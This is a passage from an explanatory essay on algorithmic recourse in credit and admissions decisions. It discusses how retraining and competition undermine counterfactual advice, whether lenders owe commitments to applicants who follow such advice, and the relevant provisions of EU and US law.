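A patient with a general score of −0.5 rehearses the answers and scores 0.5 in the examination. In the equations that König and colleagues use, patients who get this score without rehearsing have a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough to be accepted. Patients like this one, who rehearse, have only the 31% chance that their general score implies. Any mixture of the two groups has an average chance below 50%, so a retrained model rejects both.

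König and colleagues tested this with five artificial sets of equations and one model fitted to data on college students' grades. Each had one cause and one effect. They retrained the models on one third follower data and two thirds older data. The table shows how many percentage points the share of approved followers rose or fell after retraining.

| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse, individual | Causal recourse, subgroup | Improvement-focused, both versions |
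|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

Improvement-focused advice showed no loss even in the three settings that do not meet the condition on what features reveal. But König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so that the other methods would recommend changing effects. The results therefore show how badly such recommendations can fail, but not how often lenders would make them. König and colleagues also assume that the adviser knows the causal structure. A bank that mistook a sign of reliability for a cause would have the same problem, even though it would call its advice improvement-focused.

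### Does repeated retraining settle down?

After the bank retrains its model once, it gives new advice, people follow it, and the data change again. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines when this process reaches a stable model, meaning one that would stay the same if the bank retrained it on people's responses to it. Its example of gaming the model is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

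A version of their model with one feature shows what can go wrong. The score is w times the feature, and everyone raises the feature by A × w, because a larger weight makes the effort more worthwhile. Suppose the change does nothing for repayment, and the weight was 1 before anyone responded. If the feature is in standard units, each round of retraining gives

new w = 1 / (1 + A²w²)

The weight settles if A is below 2 and keeps alternating if A is above 2. With A = 1, it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and settles near 0.68. With A = 3, it ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13, so people who work on the feature when it counts for a lot then apply when it counts for very little.

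In experiments with partly simulated loan data, Avasarala and colleagues found that full retraining did not settle when people responded strongly to the model. On records of credit card customers in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every strength they tried. Their proof guarantees a stable model only if a number describing the strength of the response is below about 0.00000001, whereas they tested values as high as 15.

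In this model everyone makes the same change, and the score has no constant term. If it had one, retraining would leave the weight unchanged and subtract from every score exactly what the change had added. Nobody would be closer to approval than before, as can also happen when applicants compete for a fixed number of places.

### Competing for a fixed number of places

Suppose a bank can make ten loans a month, and the lowest successful score last month was 80. The bank tells every rejected applicant to reach 80, and 25 of them raise their scores to exactly that. Four of this month's new applicants score higher. That leaves six loans for the 25 people who followed the advice, although the bank has not changed its scoring model.

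Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, measure this with recourse reliability:

reliability = people who reached the old threshold and were successful / people who reached the old threshold

In the example it is 6 / 25, or 24%. If only six people had followed the advice, it would have been 100%.

Fonseca and colleagues simulated a competition for loans over 50 rounds, starting with 100 people. In each round, a model ranks everyone, and the ten with the highest scores get a loan and leave. The others receive advice and may act on it before the next round, when 8 to 12 newcomers join. They varied the number of newcomers and how easy it was to act on the advice, and ran each combination 20 times.

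In one version, people either reached the old threshold exactly or did nothing. Reliability was close to zero when each person had at least about a 50% chance of acting and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. With a 50% chance, about 45 of the 90 people refused in the first round would reach the threshold, but at most ten of them, or 22%, could succeed. Those who missed out stayed in the pool and tied with the next group. The threshold hardly moved in most of these runs, so a bank that checked only whether its threshold was stable would not have noticed the problem.

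When people improved by varying amounts, reliability rose and fell, and the threshold dropped if there were fewer newcomers than loans. Fonseca and colleagues count a falling threshold as a harm too, because people then work harder than they needed to. They write in their summary that reliability drops when advice is harder to follow, but in their simulation, higher values of the setting that controls this make advice easier to follow, so advice is least reliable when many people can follow it.

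A moving threshold also affects people differently depending on where they start. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, imagine two students who apply to a school's programme for gifted pupils. Both are turned down and then improve a great deal. Anne, who had just missed the cut-off, gets in at the next attempt, while Dawn, who started much lower, has still not got in after three more attempts. In a simulation with two groups, the group that started with lower scores put in more effort per success in all 20 rounds. Bell and colleagues propose a selection rule that rewards effort as well as the final score.

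### Aiming above the old threshold

In Fonseca and colleagues' simulation, successful people leave. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies the harder case in which they compete again, as they might for an annual grant. If 40% of applicants can have a grant, 40% already score at or above the cut-off. Someone who rises exactly to the cut-off only ties with the weakest of them, and no place is free. In Jabbari's experiments, following advice to reach the old threshold took effort and barely improved people's chances compared with doing nothing.

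Jabbari therefore chooses higher targets that account for how everyone else responds, and limits how much effort each person can make. With a separate target for each person, raising this limit from 0.25 to 1.5 on Californian census data increased the share of refused people who later succeeded from 9.6% to 51.4%. A single target for everyone achieved about the same share at the highest limit, with 45% less effort on average.

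These successes displace other applicants. With places for 40% of applicants, 60% are refused, and the 51.4% of them who succeed make up about 31% of all applicants. They would take more than three quarters of the places, mostly from previous winners who had done nothing wrong. Advice cannot raise the number of places, but it can change who gets one and may make the whole group better qualified.

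An adviser can reduce wasted effort by advising fewer people. In one of Jabbari's artificial datasets, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised average effort by half but raised the share who succeeded only from 13.9% to 14.4%. But the selection can be unequal. On a census dataset, the method, whose objective did not include equal treatment, advised 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women, and raised men's chances of success about twice as much as women's.

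The targets also depend on how many people follow the advice. On German credit records, 31.2% of refused people succeeded when everyone who received advice followed it. When only half followed it, 20.9% succeeded. This is more than half of 31.2% because the followers had fewer rivals.

### Advice that lasts several rounds

Ceccon and colleagues aim to give advice that stays valid for T rounds. One part of their system uses reinforcement learning, a method that improves through trial and error, to choose a target score based on recent applicants. Another part estimates from people's successes and failures how hard each feature is to change, then finds an easy way for each refused person to reach the target.

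The first part receives one reward for reliability and another for the share of refused people who carry out the advice and reapply. Without the second reward, it could achieve near-perfect reliability by recommending changes almost nobody can make.

In the simulation, ten newcomers arrived in each round and nine people succeeded. Advice to reach the last threshold was only about 40% reliable. The table shows the share of refused people who carried out the advice and reapplied under the new system and under a method that adds a fixed margin to the last threshold, when both are about 95% reliable.

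| Advice has to last | Difficulty of changes | New system | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Lower | 71% | 57% |
| 5 rounds | Lower | 45% | 36% |
| 1 round | Higher | 30% | 22% |
| 5 rounds | Higher | 25% | 16% |

Advice that lasts longer has to set a higher target, so fewer people reach it. Part of the drop between one round and five also comes from the measure, which counts people still waiting to reapply as not having reapplied. The new system does better than the fixed margin partly because it can lower the target when it predicts less competition. In one run, the last threshold was 0.63, the system recommended 0.60, and everyone who reached that score succeeded.

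Ceccon and colleagues also ran a test in which people's starting features came from the German credit records or closely resembled them. The advice had to last one round. Multiplying the share who carried out the advice by its reliability gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 people refused.

| Advice | Carried it out and reapplied | Successful | Refused again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the last threshold | 78 | 34 | 44 |
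| New system | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The number of successes hardly changes, as expected with a fixed number of places. Forty fewer people complete the changes without succeeding, but about 38 more do not complete them, and some of them will have put in a lot of effort before giving up or falling short. People who fail to reach a high target have at least not been misled about what it takes. That is a real advantage over the old advice, but a smaller one than readers might infer from the rise in reliability from 43% to 89%.

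### Costs for other people

Most methods minimise the effort of the person who receives the advice. In the degree example, each new follower has a good reason to get the degree until followers make up about 7% of the records. The next few followers remove the benefit for every degree holder. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026), a thesis from a research lab run with the bank ING, calls such effects hidden external costs. One of its propositions is that "first come, first serve" is not the best policy for giving recourse.

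The thesis includes a study in which Altmeyer and colleagues let groups of people act on advice and retrained the model after each round. Fonseca and colleagues report that the model in this study drifted considerably and that the approval threshold changed. They object that the study assumed everyone who followed the advice was approved, that people made exactly the recommended changes, and that the bank retrained in every round on all earlier data.

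The assumption about approval matters because a bank that records all these people as good customers has the same problem as one that adds counterfactual points to its training data. If the bank instead waits to see whether they repay, and many default, the retrained model will be stricter with later applicants. One of the remedies Altmeyer tests is to use a more cautious threshold when generating advice, so that each person who follows it must do more in order to protect the others.

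### From simulations to real lenders

Like the tests of drift, these experiments used no records of real people who acted on advice and reapplied. Fonseca and colleagues invented the applicants and their behaviour, and drew the labels for training their model at random. The random labels matter little in a study of ranking, where the scores only have to put people in order. But reliability depended heavily on how many people acted and how much they improved, and nobody has measured either.

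The results on competition probably apply better to universities than to most lenders, because a university has a limited number of places. If a bank approves everyone who scores 80 and can raise more money when demand is high, its applicants do not compete for loans. A bank with a fixed lending budget is somewhere in between.

The argument about causes and effects does not require a fixed number of places, and it does not depend on the simulations because its core is a proof. It is less clear how quickly a bank would notice the effect. König and colleagues retrain the model on data that show whether every follower was qualified. A real bank learns this only about the people it lends to, and perhaps only years later. Early followers could have their loans long before the records show that following the advice no longer predicts repayment, while those who take longest to act are the most likely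 to be assessed by the corrected model.

A lender could learn much of this from its own records. Fonseca and colleagues point out that it can count new and returning applicants and measure how much the returning ones have improved. It could also record which borrowers followed its advice and compare their repayments with those of other borrowers with the same features. If those who followed the advice default more often, the next retrained model will probably be less favourable to anyone still following the same advice.

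## Whether an explanation commits the decision-maker

When a lender discovers that its advice has stopped working, some people will still be following it. In the loan example, the applicant might have turned down a better-paid job to reach 2.8 years in the current one. If the bank meanwhile raises its threshold from 80 to 85, it must either refuse the applicant or make an exception. Ferrario and Loi hold that a bank takes on "counterfactual commitments" when it gives people counterfactual explanations, and that ignoring these commitments amounts to breaking a promise.

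### The argument from reliance

The argument that the bank owes the applicant something runs as follows:

1. The bank's explanation invites the applicant to rely on it.
2. Relying on it costs the applicant something.
3. Anyone who invites costly reliance, without warning that things may change, owes something to the person who relied.
4. Therefore, the bank owes something to an applicant who followed its explanation and was refused again.

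The usual objection to premise 1 is that an explanation only reports a past decision. In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recourse is recommendation rather than explanation, so a bank might say that it has explained its decision and recommended nothing. This defence is good if the bank listed whatever its model depended on, including the applicant's age, but poor if it searched only among features the applicant can change, because the main reason to restrict the search this way is to guide action. A bank might also say that the law forced it to explain, so it never volunteered an invitation, but it could still have added a warning.

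Premise 2 is true of only some applicants. Someone who simply asks for a smaller loan has given up almost nothing. Someone who gets a rise to 60,000 has more money whatever the bank decides, and might have sought the rise anyway. But the applicant who turned down another job has lost something. The bank usually can't tell these cases apart, so a duty to compensate people for their actual losses would be hard to apply.

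One objection to premise 3 is that people often rely on what others tell them without gaining any claim against them. If I buy an umbrella because of a forecast and the sun shines, the forecaster owes me nothing. A bank could add that everyone knows lenders change their criteria. But the bank, unlike the applicant, knows how often it retrains its model. It also decides when its rule changes, while the forecaster doesn't control the weather.

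So premise 3 seems right, but what the bank owes may be modest. If it gave no warning, it could make amends by granting the loan, paying compensation, or reconsidering the case, and the argument doesn't show which of these it should do. If it had given a clear warning at the start, the argument would not apply. It therefore supports a duty to warn much more firmly than a duty to lend.

### Plans that depend on the loan

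Unreliable advice can harm people beyond the wasted effort of following it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) point out in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that people make long plans in which each step is a means to the next. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A second refusal, after the person has followed the advice, upsets the whole plan. The paper cites a study of people in New Jersey whose driving licences had been suspended. Of every 100, 42 lost their jobs. About 19 of those could not find another, and about 20 found one that paid less.

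Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which provides a benefit in a range of possible circumstances. A friend, for example, helps you now and would also help you if your luck changed. They define recourse as a robust good that people have if they could get unfavourable decisions reversed in a range of circumstances, and know that they could. By this standard, advice that works only if the bank doesn't change its model provides very little recourse. They add an argument for readers who prefer Kant's ethics, in which human dignity depends on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, both of which require being able to plan.

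These are good reasons to want reliable recourse, but they don't show that the bank should pay for it. The person with the car also relies on the employer and the price of petrol. A government could offer insurance against failed advice instead of making banks honour it. The case for holding the bank responsible still depends on the argument from reliance, since the bank named the target and controls the rule.

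### What a bank could promise

Wachter and colleagues suggested a contract to honour the explanation for a stated period. Barocas and colleagues, in a passage that Ferrario and Loi quote, describe this as a proposal that the law should treat explanations as promises. That goes further than the original, which says only that companies "could contractually agree" to such terms. Ferrario and Loi complain that nobody has discussed what these contracts would contain, or whether they would work if hundreds of customers asked for explanations every few months.

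The contract would have to allow for the additional time in the job that the applicant accumulates while working towards 60,000, and state what happens if the applicant misses payments on another loan in the meantime. The bank would also want to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay, because otherwise it might have to lend to applicants who had merely gamed the model.

To be useful, a promise also has to last at least as long as the recommended change takes. A one-year promise protects an applicant who needs ten months, but not one whom the bank advised to take a three-year degree. Protecting applicants who need longer promises costs the bank more, because more can change while they are acting.

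Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest two rules borrowed from criminal law. In the United States, a law passed after an act cannot be used against the accused. By analogy, advice would stay valid forever or until a stated expiry date, even if the rules had changed for everyone else. European law also applies the milder of the old and new rules, a principle called lex mitior. If neither rule is milder for everyone, applicants would choose between them.

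Suppose the bank replaces its rule with one that gives five points for each year in the job and requires 70 points. An applicant with 52,000 and 2.8 years passes the old rule with 80 points but fails the new one with 66. An applicant with 66,000 and one year fails the old rule with 76 points but passes the new one with 71. If both had received advice before the change and could choose which rule applied, the bank would have to approve both. The analogy with criminal law is weakest here because a state that applies the milder penalty gives up some punishment, whereas a bank that applies the milder rule may lose its depositors' money.

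Ferrario and Loi would instead let the bank limit its commitment by declaring in advance the conditions under which it won't honour its explanations, such as a large movement in a published economic index or a loss of profit above a certain amount. The index is better because anyone can check it and the bank has little influence over it. Independent auditors would have to verify a claimed loss of profit. An expiry date would be a simpler limit. Vague or one-sided conditions would defeat the purpose. A letter that promises approval "if we have not changed the model or the threshold" gives fair warning but commits the bank to very little, since it can change either whenever it likes.

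Another of Ferrario and Loi's options is for the bank to guarantee that it will keep a fixed proportion of its commitments. The bank can't tell applicants at the outset whether theirs will be kept, because it learns how a retrained model treats an old counterfactual point only after retraining. But it can estimate from its records how often it has kept commitments of a certain type, such as those about raising income. Ferrario and Loi require the rule for choosing which commitments to keep to be public or independently auditable.

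They prefer to combine the two approaches. The bank would tell an applicant that it expects to act as its explanation describes in 90% of cases, that this falls to 70% in certain economic circumstances, and that in others it guarantees nothing. Suppose the chance of a downturn is 20% and we ignore the more extreme circumstances. The applicant's chance of approval after following the advice is then

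0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

If the loan is worth 2,000 to the applicant and following the advice costs 1,500, the expected benefit is 0.86 × 2,000 = 1,720, so the advice is worth following. Once a downturn is certain, the expected benefit falls to 1,400, which is less than the cost. An applicant who knows these figures can at least stop before spending the money.

The bank needs evidence for its figures, and if it has measured the reliability of its advice only in calm years, it has no basis for the 70%. A refused applicant also can't tell whether they are in the unlucky 10% or the bank has broken its promise, so someone outside the bank would need to check the totals.

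A bank could avoid committing itself by giving no advice, which Ferrario and Loi consider permissible but limiting. People would still act, but they would have to guess what the bank requires. An applicant who hears only that their income was too low may work towards 56,000 when they need 60,000. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend something close to giving no advice when even the easiest route to approval is too burdensome. The bank would describe the route but say that recourse doesn't seem feasible, so that people don't blame themselves for not taking it.

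### A hundred commitments in a recession

Suppose 100 people have followed a bank's advice when a recession begins, and each wants a loan of 10,000. The bank earns 500 from a loan that the customer repays and loses 5,000 if the customer defaults. In normal times 95 of the 100 would repay, and the bank would make 95 × 500 − 5 × 5,000 = 22,500. In the recession only 85 would repay, and the bank would lose 32,500. Suppose also that the bank can identify the 30 riskiest applicants, and that 8 of them would default, leaving 7 defaulters among the other 70.

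| What the bank does | Followers refused | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honours all 100 commitments | 0 | 32,500 |
| Honours 70, chosen at random | 30 | 22,750 |
| Honours the 70 safest | 30 | 3,500 |
| Honours none | 100 | 0 |

The bank saves 29,000 by refusing the 30 riskiest applicants. If each of them spent 1,500 on following the advice and got nothing else out of it, they lose 45,000 in total, more than the bank saves. If half of that spending has lasting value, they lose 22,500. Breaking the commitments therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the total loss, but it does move much of it from the bank to the applicants. The eight who would have defaulted may be better off being refused.

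Ferrario and Loi suggest that the bank could cover the cost of its commitments by charging more for safer loans or by spreading the cost among many stakeholders. A loss of 32,500 split among 10,000 other borrowers comes to 3.25 each. These borrowers had no part in the bargain, but they would hardly notice the charge.

Alternatively, people who receive the advice could pay for the commitment in advance. Honouring a commitment costs the bank an average of 325 in a recession, so with a 20% chance of a recession the expected cost is 65. Someone about to spend 1,500 might gladly pay that. The bank would have to hold reserves, because a recession makes all its commitments expensive at once. It could also refuse the 30 riskiest people and pay each of them up to 966 in compensation without losing more than it would by lending to them.

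Ferrario and Loi make a Kantian argument against honouring every commitment. Under Kant's test, a principle is acceptable only if one could want everybody to act on it. If every lender lent to everyone who had met the terms of an old explanation, even those its updated model predicted would default, the financial system would probably collapse and nobody could lend.

Whether it would collapse depends on how many commitments each bank has made relative to its other borrowers. A bank with 100 commitments and 10,000 other borrowers can easily honour them all, and so could every other bank in the same position. With 10,000 commitments and 10,000 other borrowers, the loss would be 325 for each of those borrowers, and some banks might fail. Kant's example of a false promise doesn't depend on these numbers, because if everyone made promises they didn't intend to keep, nobody would believe promises.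 Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that breaking the commitments fails Kant's test too. They conclude that a bank has a moral duty to state its limits in advance, which seems right even if the danger of collapse is smaller than they suggest.

Ferrario and Loi give a consequentialist argument for breaking some commitments. A bank that honours them all and goes bankrupt fails its shareholders and everyone else who depends on it, so breaking a few may reduce the total number broken. But this justifies breaking only as many as the bank must to survive. If the bank in the example can absorb a loss of 32,500, it would be breaking commitments to protect its profits. They accept that too, as part of a balance between trustworthiness and profitability, but it needs a stronger defence than the threat of bankruptcy.

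Counting broken commitments also gives each one the same weight, whether the person gave up three years for a degree or only filled in a form. The riskiest applicants probably include many with little in savings, who would be hurt most by the wasted effort. A bank that wanted to do the least harm would consider the time and effort each person had put in as well as how likely they were to repay.

### What the law requires

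The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

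The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (the judgment is available from the legal database BAILII). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract at 10 euros a month because the agency's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. Yet the information the agency gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

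The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result", which is a counterfactual explanation. An expert in the case had wanted the agency to disclose more, including a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check what it told her.

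All of this concerns the decision the company has already made. The Court said the explanation's main purpose is to help people give their view of the decision and contest it. Article 15 also covers the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which lie in the future, but the Austrian court had not asked about them. European data protection authorities suggest in their guidelines that an insurer could include tips on driving habits that would lower a customer's premium. Giving such tips doesn't commit the insurer to keeping its formula.

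If the bank uses a fully automated model to refuse the loan applicant again, that is a new decision, and the applicant has the same rights as before. They can find out that a year in the job now counts for five points, but Article 15 gives them no right to the ten points it used to count for.

In CK's case, the agency calculated the score and the phone operator refused the contract, so an explanation from the agency could not have committed the operator to anything. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend that advice from third parties carry a very clear warning that the rules may change.

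Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed that it should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A draft compromise between the member states left this proposal out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In July 2026 the planned amendments to the GDPR were still before the Council and the European Parliament, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports.

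The EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of "the decision taken", which again refers to the past. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when an employee makes the final decision with a model's help and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions don't apply.

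It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. Its listed starting date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those for classifying them. For systems that assess creditworthiness, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, while Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* lists Article 86 in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that dates the amendments do not address stay the same. A lender could still argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems it covers.

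Under another amendment, the Act will apply to most high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a bank could retrain its model often enough to invalidate most of the advice it gives and still legally be using the same system.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit. Barocas and colleagues call these "principal reason" explanations and describe them as well established in US credit law. In the loan example, the notice could cite insufficient income and length of employment without saying that 60,000 would have been enough. The notice reports a past decision and doesn't have to include a target for the future. If the bank refuses a second application, it must give reasons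 again, but it doesn't have to lend on the earlier terms.

### Legitimate expectations

Public law comes closer to making advice binding. Courts in several countries protect legitimate expectations, which a public body can create by making a clear promise or following a settled practice. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal ruled that a health authority could not close a home for severely disabled people after promising Pamela Coughlan and a few other residents that they could live there for life. The court gave weight to the small number of people involved and to the likelihood that keeping the promise would have only financial consequences for the authority.

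In Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's example of changing rules, a university student learns what average grade they need to enter a computer science course. The student retakes several classes over a year and reaches that grade, but the university has raised the requirement because of higher demand. At a public university in England, the student might argue that they had a legitimate expectation. The argument would be strong if the university had promised a place to anyone who reached the grade within a year. It would be weak if the university had only stated the current requirement, and weaker still if it had warned that this could change. A university that advises thousands of applicants is also in a different position from a health authority that made a promise to a few residents.

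The doctrine doesn't normally apply to private banks. For them, the nearest equivalent in American law is promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise even without a contract if the person who made it should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. This resembles the argument from reliance, but it requires a promise rather than just an invitation. A bank could be making a promise if it says "Raise your income to 60,000 by next January and we will approve the loan", but probably not if it says "Had your income been 60,000, we would have approved the loan".
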